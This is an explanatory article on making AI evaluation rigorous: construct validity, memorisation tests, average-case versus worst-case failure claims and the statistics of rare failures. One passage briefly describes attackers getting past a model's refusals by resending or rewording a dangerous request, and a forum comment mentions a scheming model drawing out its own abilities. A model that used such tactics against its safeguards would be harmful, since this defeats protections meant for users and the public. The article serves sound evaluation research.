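# A Science of AI Evaluations: What Tests Measure, Average-Case and Worst-Case Claims, and the Path to Industry Standards

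## What AI evaluations are and the call to make them a science

An AI evaluation tests an AI model, or a system built around one, to support a claim about it. The claim might be that a model can find flaws in software, or that it rarely complies when a user asks for help with fraud. Most evaluations of language models use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have compared AI systems this way since the 1980s, but people have used the scores differently since about 2023. AI companies now consult them when deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards, and European law refers to them.

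Usage of these words varies. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks and "testing run" for the whole exercise. A footnote adds that others call the single set a benchmark and the whole exercise an evaluation. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found six traditions that had developed largely separately. People in the benchmarking tradition hold test conditions constant to compare systems. The short form "evals" often refers more narrowly to another tradition, in which people look for unsafe behaviour, often the worst they can find, and rely heavily on red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. Even "capability evaluation" means different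 things to a regulator asking whether a system is safe to release and a firm asking whether it can take over an office task.

### From prompt to score

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) maintains a software package called Inspect. In the *Tutorial* for Inspect, every automated evaluation has a dataset of items, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model and a "scorer" that grades the answer. One example tests advice on computer security. An item asks how to store passwords for an authentication database, and its target answer is strong hashing algorithms with salt, such as Argon2 or bcrypt. The solver first tells the model to act as a security expert who replies in a few words, then sends the question. Because a correct reply can be worded in many ways, a language model compares the reply with the target and marks it right or wrong. The model under test does this grading itself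 unless the tester names another grader. The program then averages the marks over all the items to get the score.

Other items need less judgement. HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense about physical situations, offers several continuations of a short scene, and the scorer only checks whether the model picked the right letter. Other tests are for AI agents, which act over many steps. In a "capture the flag" item, the model gets a sealed-off Linux machine with a secret string hidden on it. The model runs commands, reads the output and tries again, and it passes if its answer contains the string. The tutorial's version allows up to three submissions and thirty messages.

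Someone chose that cap, the security expert's role, and the grading model. Changing any of these choices can change the tested model's score.

A score also describes performance on only one set of items, and most people want to know more than that. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, illustrates this with mazes. A tester can report that a system solved 80 per cent of the mazes in a set, but if the mazes were all trivially easy, readers learn little about the system from that figure. The tester could instead report the largest maze the system reliably solves, which should stay the same when the set changes. Burden calls this second approach capability-oriented. It takes more work because the tester has to understand what makes a maze hard.

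### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it performs at its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition, under which a system has the capability to do X if and only if it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". This is hard to test because a model that fails an item may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread the format or received a poor prompt. Testers therefore need elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or further training.

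A propensity is what a model tends to do under given conditions. *A Starter Guide For Evals*, a primer from Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, contrasts what a model "can" do with what it "wants" to do. Testing for one does not establish the other. A very powerful model, for example, might be able to design a new pandemic virus but never do so.

Having more of a capability doesn't lower a model's score, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test item that offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of one half, or $500 with a probability of 1 per cent. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best choice. The researchers kept the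 items easy so that a wrong answer would reflect a model's propensity and not a lack of skill. They then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and estimated how far each had shifted. The estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks outside it, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone.

That is encouraging, though the work covered only four traits, including a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to more traits from psychological research on AI. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe their framework as the first formal one for propensities, which suggests that the study of propensities started late.

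### Why the results carry weight

METR, a research organisation that also tests models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve AI developers had published policies for severe risks by December 2025. Anthropic issued its first such policy in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Such policies commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific ability at which the risk would become severe and the developer would need new safeguards. A test that wrongly places a model below a threshold can delay safeguards, while one that wrongly places it above wastes the company's money and time.

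The European Union's AI Act relies on evaluation in two ways. Article 51 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which must be established with suitable technical tools. Article 55 requires the developers of those models to perform evaluations that identify and reduce systemic risks. As Burden and colleagues point out, the word "evaluation" covers both measuring an ability and finding a danger, and a test suited to one purpose may not suit the other.

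### Apollo Research's argument

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (January 2024) argued for a more rigorous discipline of evaluation when company policies of this kind were a few months old. If a test result can stop a company from releasing a product, the company may fight the decision in court. Apollo Research thought that the evaluations of the time would not survive such scrutiny and called them "much more an art than a science".

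Its main evidence was that scores depended too much on method. Subtle changes in prompt formatting had moved some open models' accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. Its second piece of evidence was the difficulty of finding a model's maximum ability. Google's Gemini Ultra had just set a record on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with a new way of prompting. When testers instead sampled 32 answers from each model and took the majority vote, OpenAI's older GPT-4 still scored higher. Days later, Microsoft used yet another prompting technique to take the record with GPT-4. Anyone who had declared an earlier score to be GPT-4's maximum would have been wrong within the week. Similarly, when a safety test finds no dangerous ability, a better prompt may later reveal one.

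Apollo Research proposed that fields mature in stages. In a nascent field researchers explore, define basic terms and share few practices. Later, companies, academics, auditors and officials settle on informal norms, which are still too loose to support comprehensive laws. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and is then "ready for law": people broadly agree on the techniques, and the consequences of any particular result are clear beforehand. The model for this sequence was aviation. A mature science of evaluation, on this account, could answer six questions:

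- What precisely does the evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
- How much of the space of possible inputs does it cover? A single prompt without paraphrases covers very little.
- Does the result hold under different conditions and in other contexts?
- How can testers get the same result consistently when they run the test again?
- Does the test support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome occurs less than once in 10,000 normal uses?
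- How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

Apollo Research reduced these to two central questions for the research itself. The first is whether testers are measuring the right quantity. Someone testing whether a model uses violent language may collect blatant examples and miss subtle ones, so the test needs construct validity, meaning that the score is evidence about the quality in question. The tester also has to decide whether the claim concerns average or worst-case behaviour. The second question is how far anyone can trust the result, which depends on coverage, hidden biases such as test answers leaking into the procedure, statistical significance, and how much more testers would have found with a stronger elicitation method.

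The post was a call to action, and Apollo Research said it was not outlining a solution. Events have not followed the post's sequence, because regulation came first and evaluators are still working out how to meet it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, final since July 2025, requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support those qualities were "only beginning to emerge".

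### Early objections

One complaint was that much of this science already existed. The newsletter *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2024) applauded the initiative but had comments on "culture, history, and reinventing the wheel". That July, Burden argued that AI researchers had mostly ignored over a century of work by psychologists and students of animal behaviour on how to test abilities that nobody can observe directly. Apollo Research's post does credit earlier work on fairness and on benchmarks, and it recommends learning from other disciplines. But its example is physics, with its strict thresholds for statistical significance, and physics is little help in deciding what "reasoning" or "deception" should mean in a test.

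Burden did not think the older methods would transfer to machines unchanged. Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a grid of symbols, are a good indicator of general problem-solving in humans. But computer programs that can do little else have beaten most people at them since the 1990s. So the older literature offers the right questions and many useful techniques, but researchers still have to check each technique again on machines.

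Apollo Research's post also appeared on the forum LessWrong, under the title *We need a science of evals*, and a commenter there objected that "evals" lumps together tests with little in common. Propensity tests measure whether a model will do something in practice, while capability tests measure whether it could. The commenter split capability tests further by who is drawing the ability out: a scheming model acting on its own, people using today's tools, or people some years from now with a model whose files anyone can download. The commenter thought a science of capability evaluations alone might have been a clearer goal. The authors replied that they had found the scope hard to set. They agreed that the subcategories needed separate work, but said testers need grounds for confidence whichever kind of test they run. They do, but the grounds differ. A capability result depends on how hard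 the testers tried to elicit the ability, while a propensity result depends on whether the test situations resemble real ones. Later practice has separated the categories, as the commenter suggested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited its 2026 guide to automated evaluations, largely of capabilities, and left propensity tests and red-teaming for other documents.

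Another commenter doubted that policy needs proof of the form "this model will never do Y", since showing that a model did something alarming once is far easier and may be enough to make people act. The authors replied that they wanted both kinds of evidence, and that people will treat a failure to find danger as reassurance whatever the testers say, especially when a release depends on it. This seems the stronger point, because under company thresholds a developer that finds no dangerous ability carries on. The thoroughness of the search is therefore part of the result. Apollo Research had suggested reporting it as the amount of computation a tester spent before the behaviour first appeared, but the discussion soon raised the problem that an undiscovered method may exist that needs less computation.

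In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) raised a different worry, that people might be building evaluations just to be doing something. He judged proposals by whether the capability could be measured rigorously, whether the test would be informative across a wide range of ability, whether the capability was clearly worrying, and whether the result would prompt a useful response. He often saw proposals that met none of these criteria. When nobody knows what action a result should trigger, he thought working out the action was often more valuable than building the test. He expected demonstrations and new model releases to influence people more than evaluations would. He thought an evaluation could still be worthwhile if it gave insight or persuaded people, but he suspected that one designed to do both would do neither well.

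His example of a capability that worried only people who were already convinced was the automation of AI research. That example is now out of date, because METR has since reviewed a section on that risk in a report Anthropic issued in February 2026. The company policies partly meet his demand for a response, because they tie safeguards to thresholds in advance. They do less well on his criterion about range, because a test built around a single threshold is informative only during the short period when models are close to crossing it.

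## Turning a vague concept into something a test can measure

Apollo Research's first question was what precisely an evaluation measures. Social scientists have faced the same question for decades. They can measure a person's height directly, but not personality or how democratic a country is. Researchers call such a quality a construct and infer it from things they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to check that inference, under the name construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a language model's capabilities as constructs.

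In 2001 Robert Adcock and David Collier published a framework to help political scientists with this problem. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper mostly by staff at Microsoft Research, adapted it to AI. It has four levels:

- The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
- The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which links the term to things a tester could observe.
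- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the numbers, such as instructions for graders, scoring rules and software.
- The measurements are the numbers themselves.

### From concept to number

Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. People disagree about which groups to include and what counts as demeaning, so the background concept is very broad. A tester might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, then look in fields such as sociolinguistics for the forms that demeaning text takes, like comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The tester turns each form into an indicator, a variable that counts how often the form occurs in a model's output, and defines the amount of demeaning text as the sum of the counts. This completes the definition, but the tester still has to decide how to do the counting.

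To build the instrument, the tester first chooses who will do the counting. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, cost the least but may need more training. The tester then writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, runs a pilot to find ambiguities, and sets a procedure for adding up the counts. Applying the instrument to a set of outputs gives the measurements.

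Mistakes can enter at every step, and different people can catch them. A colleague who reads the definition might notice that the list of forms has no slurs. A disabled reader might object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". Neither needs to understand code, which is a major reason to write the definition down separately. Checking the instrument against the definition takes more technical skill. For example, an auditor might find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum.

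The tester can check the measurements against what people already know. If demeaning text is a common cause of user complaints but the scores are unrelated to complaints, either the definition or the instrument is wrong. To find out which, the tester can keep the definition and change the instrument, for instance by replacing human graders with a trained classifier. If the classifier's counts do correlate with complaints, the problem is probably the graders or their guidelines. Wallach and colleagues also want testers to consider what happens when people act on the measurements. For example, a filter based on them might block members of the demeaned groups who want help writing about their own lives.

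Benchmark designers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, came with only broad definitions, so their crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. If they disagreed, the score mixes two concepts in unknown proportions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) quotes Adcock and Collier's earlier warning that a researcher who checks validity against a concept with several competing meanings may get a different answer for each one.

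### Population, context and metric

The meaning of a test result depends on more than a clear definition of the concept. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) sets out a companion framework, also from Microsoft Research, that describes every measurement task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. The tester has to take all four parts (amount, concept, instances and population) from a vague idea to a definition and then to a procedure.

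Their example is ChatSearch, an imaginary conversational search engine. Red-teamers have shown that it can produce stereotypes, and its developers want to know how often it does so in typical use. If the developers reuse the red-teamers' prompts, they will vastly overestimate the frequency, because the red-teamers chose those prompts to provoke bad answers. Adversarial prompts would be the right population for a different purpose, such as building a tool to prevent the stereotypes.

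Typical use is hard to sample before a product is released. Developers can't simply reuse the questions people asked an older product, because what a user types next depends on the product's last reply. Wallach and colleagues mention simulated users as one option, but developers would then have to check that these behave like real users.

The context of use also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* takes this context to include the interface, the settings, any tools the model can call and the limits on its computation. A result for a model with web search may not hold for the same model without it.

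Testers also have to choose a metric. Suppose 10 of ChatSearch's 10,000 responses contain a stereotype. The rate is 0.1 per cent whether ten users saw one each or one user saw all ten, so a tester who cares how many people were affected needs a different metric. The *Conceptual Framework* points out that testers who confuse a metric with the quality it stands for can no longer ask whether the metric is a good one.

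Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework covers what testers should specify but not how to carry out the work. It also doesn't cover how to choose what to measure or what to decide based on the results.

### Memorisation, defined twice

A privacy researcher or a copyright lawyer might want to know how much of its training data a language model has memorised. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction. A model has memorised a text if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, store the text in some form. Extraction happens when the model reproduces the text in its output. Researchers usually can't find a stored text by inspecting the weights, so they use extraction as evidence of memorisation. In one common test, the tester gives the model the opening of a passage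 and checks whether the model's continuation exactly matches the original. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) applies this test to *The Great Gatsby*.

Privacy researchers worry about cases like a hospital releasing a model it trained on patients' records. Carlini (2025) explains in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright* that he therefore looks for personal details such as phone numbers, tries to provoke the worst case, and reports lower bounds. His team confirmed 600 memorised passages in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. But they checked only 1,800 candidates, all by hand, so the model had probably memorised far more.

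*Scrub It Out!* (2025) defines memorisation in a way that a test can measure. A string *s* counts as memorised if the training data contains some text *p* followed by *s*, and *s* is the model's most likely continuation of *p*. The string can be as short as a single e-mail address.

The lawyer needs something else, because US copyright protects original expression and not facts. A model that recites a phone number doesn't infringe copyright. A model that continues a novel in entirely new words may still infringe if it reproduces the distinctive characters and their relationships. For these reasons, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) conclude in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that memorisation is neither necessary nor sufficient for infringement. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that US courts ask whether an output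 is substantially similar to the original and don't require identical text.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the model itself can be an illegal copy. In 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of some song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy inside a model only when people can easily extract the work. The lawyer in this example avoids this dispute by complaining only about outputs. The measurements in the table are illustrative.

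| Level | Privacy researcher | Copyright lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | The model has kept some of its training data | The same |
| Systematised concept | The model completes a personal e-mail address exactly, given the text that came before it in training | An output is substantially similar to the protected expression in a novel from the training data |
| Instrument | 1,000 prompts that each stop just before an address, and a program that looks for exact matches | Requests for scenes from 200 novels, and trained readers who compare the outputs with the books |
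| Measurements (illustrative) | 40 of 1,000 addresses | 0 of 200 novels |

If neither tester allows any failures, the model fails the privacy test and passes the copyright test. A developer who removed every e-mail address from the training data but kept the novels might get the opposite result. Even if both testers made no mistakes, a reader who saw only the words "memorisation score" would not know which result to expect.

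Either instrument could still count a guess as memorisation. The text before an e-mail address often includes the owner's name. In the example from *Scrub It Out!*, the name Daniel comes just before daniel@gmail.com, so a model could guess the address without having seen it. The privacy researcher should therefore give the same prompts to a model that was not trained on this data, and discount any addresses it also completes. Carlini's team used a similar control when they showed that larger models memorise more.

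Cooper describes a similar fault in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which people had asked him about because they hoped to use it in copyright lawsuits. Its headline result was that models could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book after some further training. For each excerpt, the researchers gave the model a detailed plot summary, collected 100 outputs, and counted every run of five or more words that also appeared anywhere in the book. They removed overlaps with the prompt, but only those at least five words long. The usual standard in the field is a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about 37 words. A shorter run, such as "two cups on the table", may just be ordinary English, or the summary may have suggested it. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copies hundreds of words long, but he objects to the 85–90 per cent figure.

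But the 50-token standard wouldn't suit either tester in the table, because an e-mail address is much shorter than that and a paraphrased scene may contain no long match. Some developers use looser rules. In its report on the Gemma 3 models, Google counts both exact matches and approximate ones that differ from the original by up to 10 per cent, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026). The right threshold depends on the tester's definition.

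Carlini objects to the denominator in a court filing that cited his team's study of image generators. The filing said the study found 109 copies among 175 million generated images, or about one in 1.6 million. The team had picked 350,000 training images that the model might have memorised and generated 500 images for each. Carlini thinks the correct denominator is 350,000, which makes the rate about one in 3,200. Even that rate is of little use to a court, because the team was looking for private information and might have found many more copies if it had looked for art.

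### Evidence that a test measures what it should

Testers have no known correct values for a construct, so they need several kinds of evidence that a test measures it. The simplest is content validity, the degree to which a test covers the important parts of the concept it is meant to measure. A privacy test that contains only e-mail addresses has poor content validity if the concern is hospital records. An expert on medical privacy could see that without running the test.

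Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same concept. The privacy researcher could rank twenty models by how many addresses they complete, rank them again with a different extraction method, and compare the two lists. Disagreement is harder to interpret than agreement. MATH and FrontierMath both test mathematical reasoning, but MATH was designed with problem-solving in mind, and FrontierMath with contributions to research. If models rank differently on the two, one benchmark may be faulty, or both may be good tests of different concepts.

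A test has discriminant validity if its scores don't simply follow a quality other than the one it is meant to measure. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The text doesn't give the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran many models on BBQ and other benchmarks and compared the rankings. On average, BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias tests (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). That suggests BBQ accuracy measures reasoning at least as much as bias.

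A score has predictive validity if it predicts something outside the test. The privacy test's score, for example, might predict how many leaks people report after a model's release. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) adds a stricter requirement, incremental validity, which means that the score should provide information that a general measure of ability doesn't. A test of common sense might predict customer satisfaction only because stronger models are better at everything, in which case a company that already knew which models were strongest would learn nothing from it.

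### Definition or prediction

Researchers disagree about whether a test needs a definition if its scores predict useful things. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the strict view that, without evidence of construct validity, many benchmarks are "largely useless". In its example of mathematical ability, a software engineer may want to know whether a model will be accurate in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare the model with human thinkers. Neither can tell whether to use a test until someone says which ability it is meant to measure. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the related argument that a score, on its own, measures performance on one dataset and one specific problem. There are well-established conditions for extending the score to new data drawn at random from the same source. Conclusions about a general task, such as image classification,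 need further assumptions about the data, the scoring and the structure of the problem.

The best evidence for relying on prediction comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Models that did better on ImageNet also tended to do better on many other datasets, so researchers could use it to predict which models would do better elsewhere without settling what it means to recognise an object. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes an extreme check of this pattern, in which researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

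However, only the rankings carried over. Accuracy figures changed from one dataset to another, even when the datasets were similar. This is a serious limit for safety testing, because a company's capability threshold is an absolute level, and knowing that one model outranks another doesn't show whether either has crossed it. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) notes that even the rankings are stable only when all the models trained on the same data. Rival companies' language models generally didn't.

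The two approaches can give opposite results for the same benchmarks, as *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found with tests of economically useful work. The structural check was whether these tests still formed a distinct group once what they shared with every other benchmark was removed. The predictive check was whether a profile of several abilities forecast their scores better than one general score did. The paper concludes that anyone who calls a benchmark valid should name the kind of check behind the claim.

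It is enough for a test to predict an outcome when people have seen that outcome many times, the next model resembles the earlier ones, and the decision is about that outcome. If a company's benchmark has predicted how many customers' problems each of twenty models would solve, the company can use the score to choose among similar models without knowing whether the benchmark measures reasoning or general knowledge. The company still has to define a solved problem, and defining an outcome like "unfair treatment" is as hard as defining the construct.

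The correlation can fail when a new model differs from the old ones. Perhaps the earlier models scored well because of their broad knowledge, which also helped customers. If a developer then trains a model on questions much like the benchmark's, its score will rise, but customers may notice no improvement. This is a case of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Someone who understood why the benchmark had worked, and not only that the correlation existed, would have reason to distrust the new score before customers complained.

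For the most severe risks, waiting for outcomes is not acceptable, and there may be no past outcomes to learn from. A biology test, for example, cannot be checked against a record of AI-assisted pandemics. The tester has to define the dangerous ability, explain why the test's tasks require it, and let biologists criticise both the definition and the explanation. Wallach and colleagues want stronger evidence of validity when the stakes are high. For a test like this, most of that evidence has to come from the definition and the content of the tasks.

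## What average-case and worst-case claims say, and how much testing each needs

Once a tester has defined a failure, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose of a medicine, they can make an average-case claim, that the failure rarely happens, or a worst-case claim, that nobody can make it happen. Apollo Research listed the choice between them among its open questions. The choice matters because good evidence for one claim can be almost useless for the other.

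### Four quantities

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a correct answer once and a wrong one the next time. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Most claims concern one of four quantities:

- The mean failure rate is the average elicitation probability over a stated distribution of queries, counting each query as often as it occurs.
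- The worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability in a stated set of queries.
- The chance of at least one failure in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the mean failure rate and each use is an independent draw from the distribution.
- The upper limit of a capability is the highest success rate that any elicitation method in a stated set can get out of the model.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) adds the behaviour frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

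A hypothetical chatbot receives 1,000 different queries equally often. It gives a wrong dose half the time on one query and never on the other 999, so its mean failure rate is 0.05 per cent and its worst-query risk is 50 per cent. A second chatbot gives a wrong dose 0.05 per cent of the time on every query. The two have the same mean failure rate and the same chance of at least one failure in 1,000 uses, 39 per cent, but the second chatbot's worst-query risk is only 0.05 per cent.

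Testers can miss such failures if they check only one answer per query. Many set a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, found that this underestimates the risk of rare, dangerous answers. A bad answer that the model gives one time in five may never appear in the test, but users who get randomly sampled answers will see it.

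The mean depends on the distribution as well as the model. Software engineers call a distribution of real use an operational profile, and Zhao (2026) therefore argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same model has a different reliability for each group of users. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. Someone whose questions resemble the easier set nine times out of ten would get correct answers about 87 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite mix about 59 per cent.

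### Who picks the input, and with what effort

A worst-case claim needs a stated set of inputs even more than an average-case claim does. Under ordinary sampling, a language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability. If "worst case" includes anything that could happen, every model fails, and the claim can't be used to tell which models are safer.

Which inputs matter depends on who chooses them. Rare faults matter little when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker who knows which input triggers a rare fault can cause a failure at any time. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

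Ordinary users fall somewhere in between, because they rephrase a question or try again when they dislike the answer. If a query has an elicitation probability of 5 per cent, an unskilled user who sends it twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

Testers could state their effort as the amount of computation they used, as Apollo Research suggested in a post. The post's example of 10¹⁰ operations is only illustrative, since a model with a billion parameters needs about that many to write five word fragments. A realistic figure would let readers compare the tester's search with what a hobbyist, a criminal group or a government could carry out.

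Computation is an incomplete measure of effort, since an expert who guesses the right prompt uses hardly any. Luck also affects how much effort a test measures. If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of working, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the middle 95 per cent of searches take between about 25 and 3,700. A tester should therefore repeat the search several times before quoting a figure.

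### What one success proves

One success is enough to show that a model can do a task, such as writing a working attack on a piece of software. The tester first has to rule out a leaked answer or, on a multiple-choice question, a lucky guess. Showing that the model succeeds reliably takes repeated trials.

Failures prove much less than successes. If the model fails 100 times out of 100, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its success rate is below about 3 per cent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) note in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the usual way of estimating the margin of error gives zero when there are no successes. A careless report could therefore state the success rate as exactly 0 per cent, with no uncertainty.

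Even the 3 per cent limit applies only to the prompt and tools that the tester used. A million more failures with the same prompt would lower the limit for that prompt, but wouldn't show how often a better prompt would succeed. So a tester who wants to know the most a model can do gains more from better elicitation than from more trials.

One failure refutes the safety claim that a model never fails, but no number of successes can prove it.

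### How many trials a claim needs

A tester can still show that failures are rare. If a model fails with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show at 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs enough trials that a model failing at or above that rate would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure. That takes 29,956 trials. In general, the number is roughly three divided by the limit on the failure rate, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million trials.

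More modest claims need little testing. In Zhao's example, a company will accept a customer-support model only if it can be 95 per cent confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5 per cent of billing disputes. Testing 119 representative conversations would be enough, provided none contained a serious failure.

The 30,000-trial test also often rejects models that meet the claim. A model that fails once in 20,000 uses has half the failure rate the claim allows, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. Even a model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 26 per cent chance of failing the test. The tester could decide beforehand to allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials.

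Measuring a small failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about ten million runs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rare failures from smaller samples.

All these figures assume independent trials. Kim and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, many versions of a school problem about juggling balls, changing the names and numbers. About 82 per cent of its errors came on versions that contained the fraction 2/7. When failures cluster like this, repeating the same prompts adds little evidence. If a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others, a tester who runs 300 random prompts 100 times each completes 30,000 trials but has only a 3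 per cent chance of including a bad prompt.

The same formula applies after release. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times, the expected number of failures is one. The chance of at least one failure is 63 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. A model that has passed the 30,000-trial test might fail almost 100 times in those million uses, because the test only showed that its failure rate was below 1 in 10,000.

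### Success on every try and on any try

Averages can also hide how failures are spread across tasks. Consider two models that both succeed 90 per cent of the time. The erratic model fails 10 per cent of the time on every task. The predictable model always fails on a tenth of the tasks and always succeeds on the rest. If a tester runs each task eight times, the two look very different:

| Expected result | Erratic model | Predictable model |
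|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved on all eight tries | 43% | 90% |
| Tasks solved on at least one try | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The 43 per cent is 0.9 to the eighth power. Researchers write the share of tasks solved on all *k* tries as pass^k, and the share solved at least once as pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu stress that testers must calculate both measures for each task before averaging. Applying the formulas to the predictable model's overall 90 per cent would give the erratic model's figures.

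Which model is better depends on the user. A programmer with software that checks each answer can rerun the erratic model until an answer passes. A firm without such a check may prefer the predictable model, if it can find out which tasks that model fails.

The choice changes again if the 90 per cent is each model's refusal rate for dangerous requests. An attacker who sends the erratic model the same request eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Repeating a refused request to the predictable model achieves nothing, but an attacker who can reword it as one the model always answers will succeed every time.

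Real models show both patterns. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task in two agent benchmarks five times. Accuracy had risen considerably, but the models still often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when models had to solve a task on all three tries instead of at least one.

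In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, the newer GPT-6 Astra was steadier on one group of tasks, where it solved every task either on all three tries or on none. On another group, 11 of the 13 agents solved no task on all three tries, and the same failures tended to recur. A single run can't show any of this, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that many papers report only an average success rate, too often from one run.

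*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes pass@k and pass^k as upper and lower bounds on performance. These bounds account only for luck, with the tasks, prompts and tools held fixed. An attacker may push a model's performance well below its pass^k, and a better elicitation method may raise it above its pass@k.

Milletarì and Kundu found that how much a model seemed to improve depended on the measure used. They compared one of Alibaba's Qwen models before and after further training on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five areas of business. But with twenty tries per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. A company buying the model would care about that improvement, but a tester looking for new dangerous abilities would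 find little change.

### The 1993 arguments about life-critical software

Engineers faced the difficulty of proving that failures are rare long before language models existed. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, a single copy would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

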